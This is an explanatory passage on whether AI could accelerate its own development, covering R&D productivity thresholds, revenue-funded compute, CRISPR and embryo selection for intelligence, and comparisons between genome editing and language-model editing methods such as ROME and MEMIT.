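Each extra point on the index has required software that is roughly 15% more efficient, which has taken roughly 15% more research effort to develop. If a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive, it makes up for the extra difficulty of the next point. If the gain is smaller, the company has to hire people or buy chips to keep up the pace. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the test if switching to the newer model had made its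 research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues looked at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point if spread evenly over the 16 points, since 1.09^16 is about 4. To pass the test over the whole period, the staff would have had to become about nine times as productive.

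The true average was probably below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and it referred to Claude Mythos Preview, not the model whose score they used. Even if each researcher did four times as much work, research as a whole would have gained less, because it also depends on compute.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. If accurate, the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff later reported to METR would put the company close to the threshold, but that figure is very weak evidence.

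The threshold is just as uncertain. The claim that software efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 estimate of progress in the main stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate of tenfold a year for the whole development process. Changing only that number in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the same 9% would be above it. But research effort may now be more than tripling each year. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of it achieves less, and the threshold goes up.

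So the calculation can't show which side of the threshold AI companies are on, but it shows what they would need to measure. A company could randomly assign its researchers either the new model or the old one and compare how much they get done. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents.

METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but this doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic's compute was still growing, and the question is whether progress would speed up without that growth.

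Passing the test once wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration. Suppose AI is especially good at rewriting the low-level code that runs on the chips, and this code is at half its maximum efficiency. AI can double that efficiency but can't improve it further. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, which end when AI has used up the improvements it is best at finding.

### Can AI pay its own way?

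The calculations so far have held the supply of chips fixed, but a company can buy more chips with the money its AI earns. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute and data, which improve the AI further. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening inside individual companies.

In their model, the strength of this loop adds to the strength of the software loop. The software loop gains 9% per point against a threshold of 15%, so it has about 60% of the strength it needs. Extra compute and data from revenue would have to supply the other 40%, and Cunningham and colleagues haven't yet estimated whether that would be enough.

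Investors were still paying for most of the expansion in 2026. Transformer puts AI companies' spending on compute at tens of billions of dollars a year. Cunningham and colleagues say the companies still get most of their budgets from investors, although they cite Epoch AI's estimate that revenue at the leading companies has been growing about threefold a year, with exceptions such as Anthropic. These are outside estimates, and the companies publish few details of what they spend on research.

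A hypothetical company spends $40 billion this year and earns $15 billion, with investors covering the rest. If its spending doubles every year and its revenue triples, then in three years it earns $405 billion, spends $320 billion, and no longer needs investors. But if investors leave today, it has to cut its spending to the $15 billion it earns, and some of that has to go on serving existing customers. That would leave less for the better models that were supposed to bring in the extra revenue.

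It is also unclear whether revenue can keep tripling. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. But chatbot users seem to value the service at far more than companies charge for it, so companies may be able to raise prices.

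AI could also get better at AI research without getting much better at the jobs customers pay for. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin with work that computers can check easily, such as making code run faster. A company's software might then improve very quickly without a similar rise in sales.

The size of the economy limits how long spending on computing hardware can keep growing. If an industry spent $100 billion on it this year and spending kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, the industry would be spending about $61 trillion a year after seven years, around half of what the world now produces annually. Spending growth has to slow long before then unless AI makes the world economy much larger, and once it slows, software would have to provide more of the improvement.

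People still decide whether any of this money goes into AI. A company's directors can spend its revenue on chips or pay it out to shareholders, and if they let an AI place the orders, they can withdraw that permission. Chip makers choose whom to supply, and customers choose whether to renew their subscriptions. People who live near a planned data centre can sometimes stop it. Local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

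## Can CRISPR make people more intelligent?

CRISPR can't currently make people more intelligent, and there is no public record of anyone trying. Doctors have used it to treat inherited diseases, usually by changing one gene in one kind of cell. Intelligence is much harder to change because thousands of DNA variants affect it, each very slightly, and researchers rarely know exactly which ones matter.

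Some parents already use embryo selection, which, unlike CRISPR, doesn't change DNA. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, which often produces several embryos. Parents can pay a company to test the embryos' DNA and then choose the one with the highest predicted IQ. The average gain is probably a few IQ points.

### How CRISPR changes DNA

DNA consists of two matching strands of chemical letters, A, C, G and T. The human genome has about three billion of these letters, and most cells hold two copies of it, one from each parent. The best-known form of CRISPR uses Cas9, a protein that bacteria use to cut up the DNA of viruses. It works like this:

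1. Scientists choose a place in the genome and make a guide RNA, a short molecule with about 20 letters that match that place.
2. They put the guide and Cas9 into a cell. Cas9 attaches to the DNA where the letters match the guide, as long as a certain short sequence comes right after them.
3. Cas9 cuts both strands.
4. The cell joins the ends back together, often losing or adding a few letters.

Cutting a gene with CRISPR is a good way to disable it. Cells read the instructions for a protein three letters at a time, so losing one letter during the repair garbles everything after it. Correcting a gene is harder. Scientists can supply a piece of DNA with the right letters for the cell to copy during the repair, but many cells join the cut ends without copying it.

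Two newer methods avoid cutting both strands. In base editing, a modified Cas9 carries an enzyme that chemically turns one letter into another, such as C into T. In prime editing, the guide also contains the new letters, and an enzyme copies them into the DNA. Prime editing can make any single-letter change, as well as small insertions and deletions. Both methods would be better suited to editing for intelligence than the original, since most of the variants researchers have linked to intelligence are single-letter differences.

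### Unintended changes

A guide may match other parts of the genome almost as well as its target, so the editor can make off-target edits, which change DNA in the wrong place. Even at the target, Cas9 can delete a long stretch of DNA around the cut, and a base editor can change a neighbouring letter of the same kind.

CRISPR may still be editing an embryo's DNA after the first cell has divided, so it can change some cells and miss others, which makes the embryo a mosaic. A clinic can remove a few cells and read their DNA, but the remaining cells may differ. Origin Genomics, an American company that studies embryo editing, lists reducing mosaicism and checking for off-target edits among its research aims, so it considers neither problem solved.

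Raising an adult's intelligence with CRISPR would require edits in the brain, which has about 86 billion nerve cells. A barrier keeps most large molecules in the blood out of the brain, and the fatty particles commonly used to deliver gene editors mostly end up in the liver. An injection into the brain reaches only the tissue around the needle. The edits might also come too late, because some variants probably affect intelligence by changing how the brain grows before birth. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, say nobody knows whether editing a living person's cells will ever work for traits that depend on very many variants, especially in tissue as hard to reach as the brain. People who hope to raise intelligence by editing therefore focus on embryos.

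### What scientists have done in people

In late 2023, according to The New World, British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease that also works for thalassaemia, a related blood disease. People with sickle-cell disease make faulty haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Doctors take blood-forming cells out of the patient and use Cas9 to disable a switch that normally turns off fetal haemoglobin, the form people make before birth. After chemotherapy clears space in the bone marrow, doctors return the edited cells, which then make fetal haemoglobin. In the trial behind the American approval, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

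In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a base editor made for him alone. He had a rare mutation that stopped his liver from clearing ammonia, which can damage the brain or kill. The team designed and tested the treatment in about six months, then gave it in three doses through a drip. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medicine, though his doctors did not call it a cure.

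Both treatments had big advantages that an attempt to raise intelligence would lack. The doctors knew which gene to change, and they could reach the right cells. They also didn't need to edit every cell, because a patient can benefit even if only some of their blood or liver cells work properly.

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui is the only person publicly known to have edited embryos that became children. In 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Some people are naturally resistant because both of their copies of CCR5 lack the same 32 DNA letters.

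He did not reproduce that natural deletion. By his own data, both of Nana's copies of the gene had changes that probably disabled them. Lulu had one normal copy and one missing 15 letters, so she is probably not resistant to HIV. Outside scientists who examined his slides also saw signs of mosaicism. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics already had a safe way to stop fathers from passing it on, so editing exposed the girls to risks for little medical benefit. A third edited child was born later, and He went to prison for three years.

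Mice without a working CCR5 gene do better on some memory tests, which led to speculation that the twins might have become more intelligent. Nobody has published evidence that they did, and mouse memory is a poor guide to human IQ.

By late 2026, companies were working on embryo editing again. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin, which takes stem cells from donated embryos and tests whether its gene-editing tools can correct mutations in them. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, called one of its experiments "the very first step". At least one other American company, Preventive, does similar work. US law forbids using edited embryos to make babies, and NPR reports that most scientists still think doing so would be premature, even though base and prime editing have made the technology more accurate.

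Tie says Origin is interested only in helping people have healthy children. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, told NPR he thinks the companies are really in the business of "embryo — and thus ultimately baby — improvement".

Some people in the field want to do more than treat or prevent disease. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025, where some attendees were openly interested in engineering smarter and stronger children.

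### Why intelligence is a hard target

Sickle-cell disease comes from a mutation in one gene, whereas intelligence is polygenic, meaning that very many DNA variants each have a small effect on it. Upbringing, schooling, illness and luck also affect it.

Researchers look for these variants with genome-wide association studies. They collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people, then check millions of places in the genome. If people with a G at some place score slightly higher on average than people with an A there, the researchers record the difference.

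Visscher and colleagues say a typical genetic variant shifts a trait like intelligence by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people vary around the average. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a typical variant would change a person's IQ by less than about 0.15 points, far too little to notice.

Most variants found this way are also only markers. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so a G with no effect of its own may nearly always be inherited with a variant a few thousand letters away that affects the brain. The G predicts higher scores, but adding it to an embryo would do nothing. A company choosing among embryos can use markers because it only needs to predict, but anyone editing an embryo has to find the causal variant.

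Researchers make a prediction by adding up a person's variants, weighted by their estimated effects, into a polygenic score. They measure its accuracy by how much of the variance between people it explains. Without a score, the best guess for a stranger's IQ is 100, with a typical error of 15 points. A score that explains 10% of the variance reduces the typical error only to about 14.2 points.

Polygenic scores for intelligence have improved a lot. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a score that explained 4.3% of the variance among young Greek men. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 11% for unrelated people. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* reports 12% for general cognitive ability at age 25,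 and 15% when researchers combined tests from different ages. The highest of these recent figures is 16.4%, from *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, which tested its score on volunteers in the UK Biobank health study. Herasight, the company behind that score, sells embryo screening, so it has a financial interest in a high figure.

These figures compare people from different families, and some of the accuracy comes from differences in home environment. For example, parents with certain variants might read more to their children. Children who inherit those variants would also hear more stories, so the variants would predict higher IQ even if they did nothing in the child's own brain. Comparing siblings removes most of this effect because they share a home. When *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over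 development* compared siblings, the association between a genetic score for cognitive skills and school achievement shrank by more than a third.

Researchers disagree about how well a polygenic score could ever predict differences in IQ between siblings. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the ceiling at 14% of the variance, based on a large sibling study published in 2022, and says the score then available explained 4.9%. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* reports a within-family association of about 0.45, which corresponds to roughly 20% of the variance (0.45²). The gap is probably due in part to the higher figure being an estimate for underlying ability, corrected for the noise in short tests, while the 14% is for test results. The higher estimate needs confirmation from researchers with no commercial stake in it.

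### Choosing the best of ten embryos

Suppose a score explains 10% of the variance in IQ, and works as well among siblings as among strangers. The average gain from choosing the best of ten embryos is then:

1. Across the population, the score's predictions have a standard deviation of √0.10 × 15, or about 4.7 IQ points.
2. Embryos from the same couple vary less, because they all draw on the same two parents. The variance is about half as large, so the standard deviation falls to 4.7 ÷ √2, or about 3.4 points.
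3. The highest of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The gain is 1.54 × 3.4, or about 5 points.

The same calculation explains most of the disagreement between published estimates. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 IQ points. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they assumed that siblings' IQs had a standard deviation of 7.5 points and that parents could pick the smartest. That is equivalent to using a genetic score that explains half the variance in IQ, several times more than any existing score.

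| Estimate | Variance explained | Average gain, best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | About 3 points |
| Worked example | 10% | About 5 points |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | 14% | About 6 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% (implied) | 11.5 points |

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* falls between the last two, with an upper bound of 9 points if a score captured a third of the variance. In their abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), Shulman and Bostrom predict that selection alone may have significant but probably not drastic effects on society over 50 years.

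Choosing from more embryos doesn't help much. Karavani and colleagues calculate that choosing from 1,000 would gain only about 1.7 times as much as choosing from ten. A typical round of IVF produces about five usable embryos, and with that number their estimate falls from 3 IQ points to 2.5. The chosen embryo may also fail to develop into a baby, so some parents end up with their second or third choice.

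The score may also work less well for the family using it. If the score's effect is a third smaller among siblings, the 5 points in the worked example become a little over 3. Most genetic studies have used people of European ancestry, and *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* reports that its score kept only 66% of its effect in African Americans.

Parents also can't predict much about their own child from an average gain. Karavani and colleagues give an optimistic example in which average parents use a genetic score that explains 15% of the variance in IQ to choose among ten embryos. Their child would have an expected IQ of about 106, but roughly a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100. The researchers also checked height predictions in 28 large families with grown children. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child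 with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five.

Better polygenic scores have roughly doubled the plausible gain since 2019, but nobody has published a test of whether children chosen as embryos using these scores turn out more intelligent. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, says most of the data on polygenic screening come from models rather than births. Professional societies have warned that the screening isn't ready for use in clinics, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, though companies already offer it.

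### Editing many variants at once

Selection can only choose among the combinations that two parents happen to produce. Editing has no such limit, so in theory it could do much more. The basic sum is:

gain = places edited × gain per place × share that are truly causal

The table assumes that each favourable letter adds 0.15 IQ points and that the clinic edits only places where both of the embryo's copies have the less favourable letter, so each successful edit adds 0.3 points. It also assumes a 1% risk of a harmful mistake at each place edited. The 1% risk and the 30% causal share are only illustrations, since nobody knows the true values.

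| Places edited | Gain if all are causal | Gain if 30% are causal | Chance of at least one harmful mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 points | 0.9 points | 10% |
| 50 | 15 points | 4.5 points | 39% |
| 100 | 30 points | 9 points | 63% |

If the causal share is 30%, a clinic would have to edit almost 60 places in the genome to match the 5-point gain from choosing among ten embryos. The strongest known variants would add more points than typical ones, so the first few edits might add more than the table's estimates. But no clinic can safely make dozens of precise edits in a human embryo.

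Visscher and colleagues made the most detailed calculation of this kind, mainly for diseases. They took variants that earlier studies had linked to each disease, assumed for the sake of illustration that these were causal, and worked out what would happen if people could edit up to ten of them. The predicted lifetime risks were:

| Disease | Unedited | After ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | Under 0.6% |
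| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

These dramatic reductions don't imply that ten edits would have a dramatic effect on IQ. Editing can greatly reduce diabetes and heart disease because it can give people a few rare variants that protect strongly against them. Nobody has found a comparable variant for IQ. Also, in the model, people get a disease once their underlying risk passes a threshold, so a modest shift can move many people below it, but IQ has no such threshold.

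Blood pressure is a closer comparison because, like intelligence, it varies continuously. The model predicts that ten edits would change it by about one standard deviation, which is equivalent to 15 points on an IQ test. A gain that large in intelligence would require variants as strong as the best ones for blood pressure, and all of them would have to be causal and edited without side effects.

Mistakes about which variants are causal can greatly reduce the benefit of editing. In the model, ten edits cut the risk of coronary artery disease about 32-fold. If the two most important variants turned out to be only markers for the causal ones, the reduction would be less than tenfold. For a continuous trait such as IQ, the loss is proportional, so if half the variants are wrong, half the gain is lost.

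Many variants also affect more than one trait, so one that protects against one disease may raise the risk of another. Visscher and colleagues warn that an embryo edited for a very large change might not survive. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* found little sign of such trade-offs, since siblings with higher cognitive scores also tended to have less heart and metabolic disease. That is reassuring for choosing between ordinary embryos, but it is weak evidence about combinations of variants that no living person has.

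Visscher and colleagues think it may become possible to edit tens or hundreds of causal variants in about 30 years, but they say it is highly uncertain whether this will be practical or desirable. They mention intelligence only as a trait that editing could conceivably change one day. Critics object to the whole project. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* covered their paper, which was published in *Nature*, under the heading "Eugenics in Nature" and stressed that many countries prohibit heritable editing.

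Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded an embryo-testing company, is far more optimistic. In Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, he estimates very roughly that improving every relevant variant at once could raise intelligence by 100 standard deviations, to an IQ of over 1,000. The estimate adds up effects measured among ordinary people and assumes they still hold far beyond the range of any brain that has ever existed. Ten variants that each make someone a millimetre taller may well add a centimetre, but nobody would expect thousands of them to produce a healthy person ten metres tall. IQ also loses its meaning at that level, because the tests rank people against each other. Hsu's estimate plausibly suggests that human intelligence hasn't reached a genetic maximum, but it doesn't show how far anyone could safely raise it.

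Casgevy gives a better reason for optimism. Visscher and colleagues point out that the common natural variant near the gene it targets has only a small effect on fetal haemoglobin, while the edit has a large one. If editors could find a few edits with large effects on intelligence, they might not have to copy thousands of weak natural variants. But scientists knew what fetal haemoglobin does and could measure it in a blood sample. They have no similar understanding of how genes produce intelligence, and they would have to wait years to learn whether an edited child was any better at reasoning.

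## How far is editing a genome like editing an AI?

Editing an AI is easier than editing a person in nearly every practical way. A developer can change any part of it, try the change on a copy and go back to the old version. But nobody understands either a genome or an AI's weights well enough to pick out the changes that would increase intelligence.

People use the comparison to argue in opposite directions. Sceptics such as Chiang point out that people don't know how to make themselves more intelligent, and conclude that human-level AI wouldn't know how to either. Others reply that people are starting to edit their own genomes, and that an AI would go further because it is easier to edit.

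### The practical differences

| | A person | An AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching what needs to change | Possible in an embryo, very hard in an adult brain | Easy for anyone with the files and enough computers |
| Predicting the effect | Good for some single-gene diseases, poor for intelligence | Fairly good for single facts, poor for general ability |
| Testing on copies | Only in cells and animals | On as many copies as the developer can afford |
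| Undoing a mistake | Rarely possible, and descendants may inherit it | Load the old files |
| Who changes | Usually a future child | A copy or a successor |

An AI doesn't automatically have this access to itself. A chatbot on a website can't open its own weights, just as a patient can't open their own cells. Its developer would have to give it the files, the computers and permission to use them.

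Being able to copy a model is probably the biggest advantage of editing an AI over editing a genome. If developers have 100 ideas for small changes that might improve a model's arithmetic, they can make 100 copies, apply one idea to each, give them all the same exam and delete the 99 worst, so it doesn't matter if most of the ideas are bad. A clinic with 100 ideas for raising intelligence would need 100 embryos and would have to wait years to give the children an IQ test, and the bad ideas would have harmed real people. AI developers can therefore make up for a lack of understanding with trial and error, at least when testing a change takes little time and computing power.

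Going back to the old files restores the model, but it doesn't undo what the faulty version did, such as deleting a customer's records.

### Changing one fact

The closest thing in AI to correcting a single gene is changing a single fact in a language model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method for this called ROME. They first had to find out where a model called GPT-2 XL stores a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle:

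1. They gave the model the start of a sentence, "The Space Needle is in downtown", and recorded the numbers it computed at every layer.
2. They scrambled the name "Space Needle" inside the model and ran the sentence again, which tended to produce a wrong answer.
3. They put the original numbers back in one place at a time, to see where this made "Seattle" likely again.

The important places were in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name. ROME treats one block of weights there as a lookup table. A list of numbers standing for the subject (the key, k) goes in, and a list standing for what the model has learned about it (the value, v) comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works out a new value that makes the model answer "Paris". It then replaces the old weights with new ones, W, so that

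W × k = v

for the Space Needle, while the values for other keys change as little as possible.

The team tested ROME on 7,500 false facts. After an edit, GPT-2 XL nearly always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for 96% of rephrased questions. For questions about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. Using ordinary further training on the new fact instead of ROME lowered that figure to 40%.

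When the team used two rival methods to make the model say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model also began to say that Robert Millikan, another physicist, worked in medicine. ROME avoided this error, but its edits work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

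### Thousands of edits

A follow-up method, MEMIT, spreads its changes over several layers and can make many edits at once. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used it to put 10,000 facts into the model GPT-J, which then answered 97% of the questions about them correctly. When they made the same edits one after another with ROME, the model answered only 21% correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27% to about 1%.

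Later researchers kept finding this kind of damage when they made edits in sequence:

- *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes 2,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, one at a time. As the edits accumulated, the model got steadily worse on neighbouring facts.
- In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), researchers made 2,000 edits in 20 rounds. General language ability held steady at first, then collapsed almost completely after the tenth round.
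- *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) covers models that write programs. After successive edits, most methods left them unable to solve nearly any of the test problems, and one model just repeated "def", a common word in code.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers a hypothesis, for others to test, about why small edits can damage a model. Some signals inside a model are much weaker than others. A disturbance of 0.01 hardly matters to a signal that normally varies by 10, but it swamps one that normally varies by 0.001. An edit that looks tiny overall can therefore wreck the weakest signals, and the effects of repeated edits add up.

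They also tested a simple system that left the weights unchanged and instead stored new facts as text and looked them up. On a model built for step-by-step reasoning, this system averaged 60 out of 100 on four tests, while AlphaEdit, the best of the weight-editing methods, averaged 24. Some edited models gave the new answer at first, then returned to the old one as they continued reasoning.

Damage can also be hard to notice. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to a model with a method designed to be gentle. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did not change. But its accuracy at answering questions from documents, some of them false, fell from 59% to 47%, even though none of the questions was about an edited fact. Random changes of the same size did far less harm. This is one researcher's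 work on two fairly small models, but it gives good reason to doubt that an unchanged exam score means a model is undamaged.

Even AlphaEdit, which was designed to protect a model's other knowledge, has a mixed record. Ren and colleagues found that it preserved mathematical reasoning through 100 edits. Anand used it to make 1,000 edits to a different model, and that model's MMLU score fell to the level of random guessing.

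Newer methods last much longer. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that calculates, after each edit, the weights that would result from making all the edits so far at once. With the simplest methods, the total change to the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits in the worst case, but with this one it stays below a fixed limit. After 10,000 edits, one model still gave the new answer 91% of the time, and its MMLU score was only two points lower than after the first 1,000. But it scored poorly throughout at leaving unrelated facts unchanged, with 11% after 1,000 edits and 9% after 10,000. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports another method that kept most language skills stable through 20,877 edits, while older methods ruined them within about 4,000.

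So the early methods at least partly caused the collapse. Liu and colleagues' guarantee also relies on keeping the original weights to calculate from, and a person has no equivalent to go back to. But all of these methods change what a model answers, and none is meant to make it more intelligent.

### One change, several effects

Edits to genes can have side effects too. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, give the example of APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but makes childhood diarrhoea less common. Removing it from an embryo to prevent dementia might make the child sicker. They suggest that people might one day add the variant for childhood and silence it later.

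Whether a gene variant helps or harms can also depend on how many copies a person inherits. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, but two cause sickle-cell disease. If each parent carries one copy, each child has a 25% chance of inheriting two.

Weights interact in a similar way. Anand took a model that had been edited with MEMIT in five layers and tested the changes separately and in combination. Each layer's changes alone had almost no effect on how the model weighed evidence, but all five together had a large effect. Removing any one layer's changes undid about half of that effect. Someone who tested each layer's changes only separately would have concluded that the edits were harmless.

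The practical difference is again in the testing. A developer can check an edited model on thousands of unrelated questions before anyone uses it, whereas a geneticist may have to wait decades to see whether an edited child develops dementia. But the developer will find only the kinds of damage they test for, as Anand's unchanged exam score shows.

### A new generation

AI companies make their models more capable mainly by training new ones, not by making edits like these.

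The genome is also a poor match for the weights. A genome contains instructions for growing a brain, which then spends years learning. The genome's nearest equivalent in AI is the network's design and training program, while the weights are more like the connections in an adult's brain. Editing an embryo's genome is therefore more like changing the training program than like editing facts with ROME, which is closer to brain surgery.

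Editing a genome and editing an AI both mainly improve a successor. Parents who edited an embryo for intelligence would be no smarter afterwards, and for the process to continue, their child would have to grow up, become a geneticist and want to edit another embryo. An AI company can give a new model the old one's job as soon as testing is done. It can also train the new model on the old one's work, whereas children inherit their parents' DNA but not their knowledge.

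Human self-improvement by editing embryos would depend on a series of people, each with their own plans. AI development also depends on a series of models, but one company can keep the same goal from one model to the next.

### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

Evolution gives us a general reason to doubt that a few simple edits could make people much more intelligent. Natural selection has been acting on human genes for a very long time. If a small change made people cleverer without drawbacks, and cleverer people had more surviving children, the change should already have spread. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) suggest asking of any proposed enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They think this question has three kinds of good answer.

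An edit that increased brain growth before birth might be worthwhile today even though it would once have been harmful. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborns. A bigger brain was therefore harder to sustain when food was scarce, and a bigger head made birth more dangerous. Many people now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections.

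Evolution may also have been unable to find a beneficial change, or too slow to spread it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a variant that raises reproductive success by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of the population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years. A typical variant linked to intelligence has such a small effect that selection would probably have spread it very slowly, even if intelligence was useful.

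Evolution can also get stuck when every small step makes things worse. The human appendix may be an example, since a smaller one seems to get infected more easily, which would stop evolution from gradually shrinking it away. A surgeon can remove the whole appendix at once. Similarly, a genetic engineer who knew which changes to make could combine many that would be harmful one at a time.

Finally, people may want things that evolution never favoured. They use contraception, for example, and they might value being good at mathematics even if it didn't lead to more children.

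These answers make gains in intelligence plausible, but they don't show which edits would produce them. Bostrom and Sandberg also warn that a proposal can seem to pass the test when it doesn't. If sleep only saved energy, a drug that let people sleep less would be worth taking now that food is plentiful. But sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, so the drug might do more harm than expected.

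Training puts similar pressure on an AI's weights. It has already adjusted them many times to raise the model's score, so anyone who proposes a small edit to improve the model in general should explain why training didn't already make it. The same kinds of explanation can apply here. The facts may have changed since training, as when a country elects a new president. Training can't normally redesign the network whose weights it adjusts. Developers may want true answers, while training mostly rewarded likely ones. More simply, the company may have stopped training to save money while the model was still improving.

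The argument is much weaker against new designs and training methods. Researchers have worked on the Transformer, today's main type of network, only since 2017, a very short time compared with human evolution. They have probably found many of the easy improvements, but they have far less reason to think they have found nearly all.

### Broken rocket cars

People's intelligence varies a lot even though their brains are built in almost the same way. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, explains why it doesn't follow that small changes to a design can produce large gains and that AI would therefore advance quickly from the level of the least intelligent person to that of the most intelligent.

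In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. If a slow one has a broken fuel tank, a mechanic might fix it in an afternoon, because somebody has already designed a fast car. An inventor whose first car goes two miles an hour has no such design to work from and might need two centuries to match the rocket cars.

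Harmful mutations keep appearing in humans, and selection removes some but never all of them. If these mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, some people are less intelligent because they have more faults in the same basic design. That variation would exist however hard it was to design a better brain, so we can't use it to judge how hard that is. Grace says mutations could plausibly cause a lot of the variation, but doesn't claim to know how much.

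If she is right, geneticists might raise intelligence by repairing faults, without designing anything new. Her view would also explain why evolution hasn't already made the improvement, since new mutations keep replacing the ones it removes.

It would be a much less useful guide to AI. A commenter asked Grace whether computers might also quickly become better versions of the same design. She replied that the best AI is by definition the best one people have designed so far, so it would be strange if developers had a much better design but only broken examples of it. This seems mostly right, though less so for any particular model. A bug in a training program can make a model perform well below what its design allows. An AI that found the bug could produce a large gain very quickly, but it couldn't repeat that gain once the bug was fixed.

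### A wider range of designs

Geneticists today mostly choose among variants that people already carry, because they can't measure the effect of a variant that nobody has. They could in theory give someone more of the favourable variants than any living person has, but that person would still have a human brain. Nobody knows how to write DNA for a different kind of brain, such as one with a new way of storing memories.

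AI developers can replace the whole design. Mamba, for example, is a language model with a different architecture from the Transformer, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes experiments applying ROME to it. Developers can also add layers, attach a separate memory or run a model on faster chips. The birth canal doesn't limit a model's size as it limits the size of a baby's head, but developers do have to pay for the model's electricity.

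A larger range of designs also contains more bad ones. A developer who can build any network still has to find out which to build, and that can take an expensive training run. Human-level AI would have far more ways to improve itself than people have to improve themselves, but it might still have trouble finding the good ones.

### Which arguments survive

The sceptics' argument from human history is weak because people have lacked the copies, quick tests and backups that AI developers have. An AI could use these too if its developers gave it access.

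Nobody has yet made people more intelligent by editing their genes. The argument from CRISPR assumes that this is already happening and that AI need only do the same thing more easily. Doctors have corrected known faults in single genes, and researchers have changed known facts in language models, but neither achievement shows that editing can make a person or a model more intelligent.

The comparison supports the narrower claim that, with the same amount of understanding, an AI should be easier to improve than a person, because developers can try many more changes and keep the ones that work. How much easier depends on whether their tests can detect a real improvement in intelligence, and evidence from human genetics can't settle that.

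## How fast could genetic improvement feed on itself, compared with AI?

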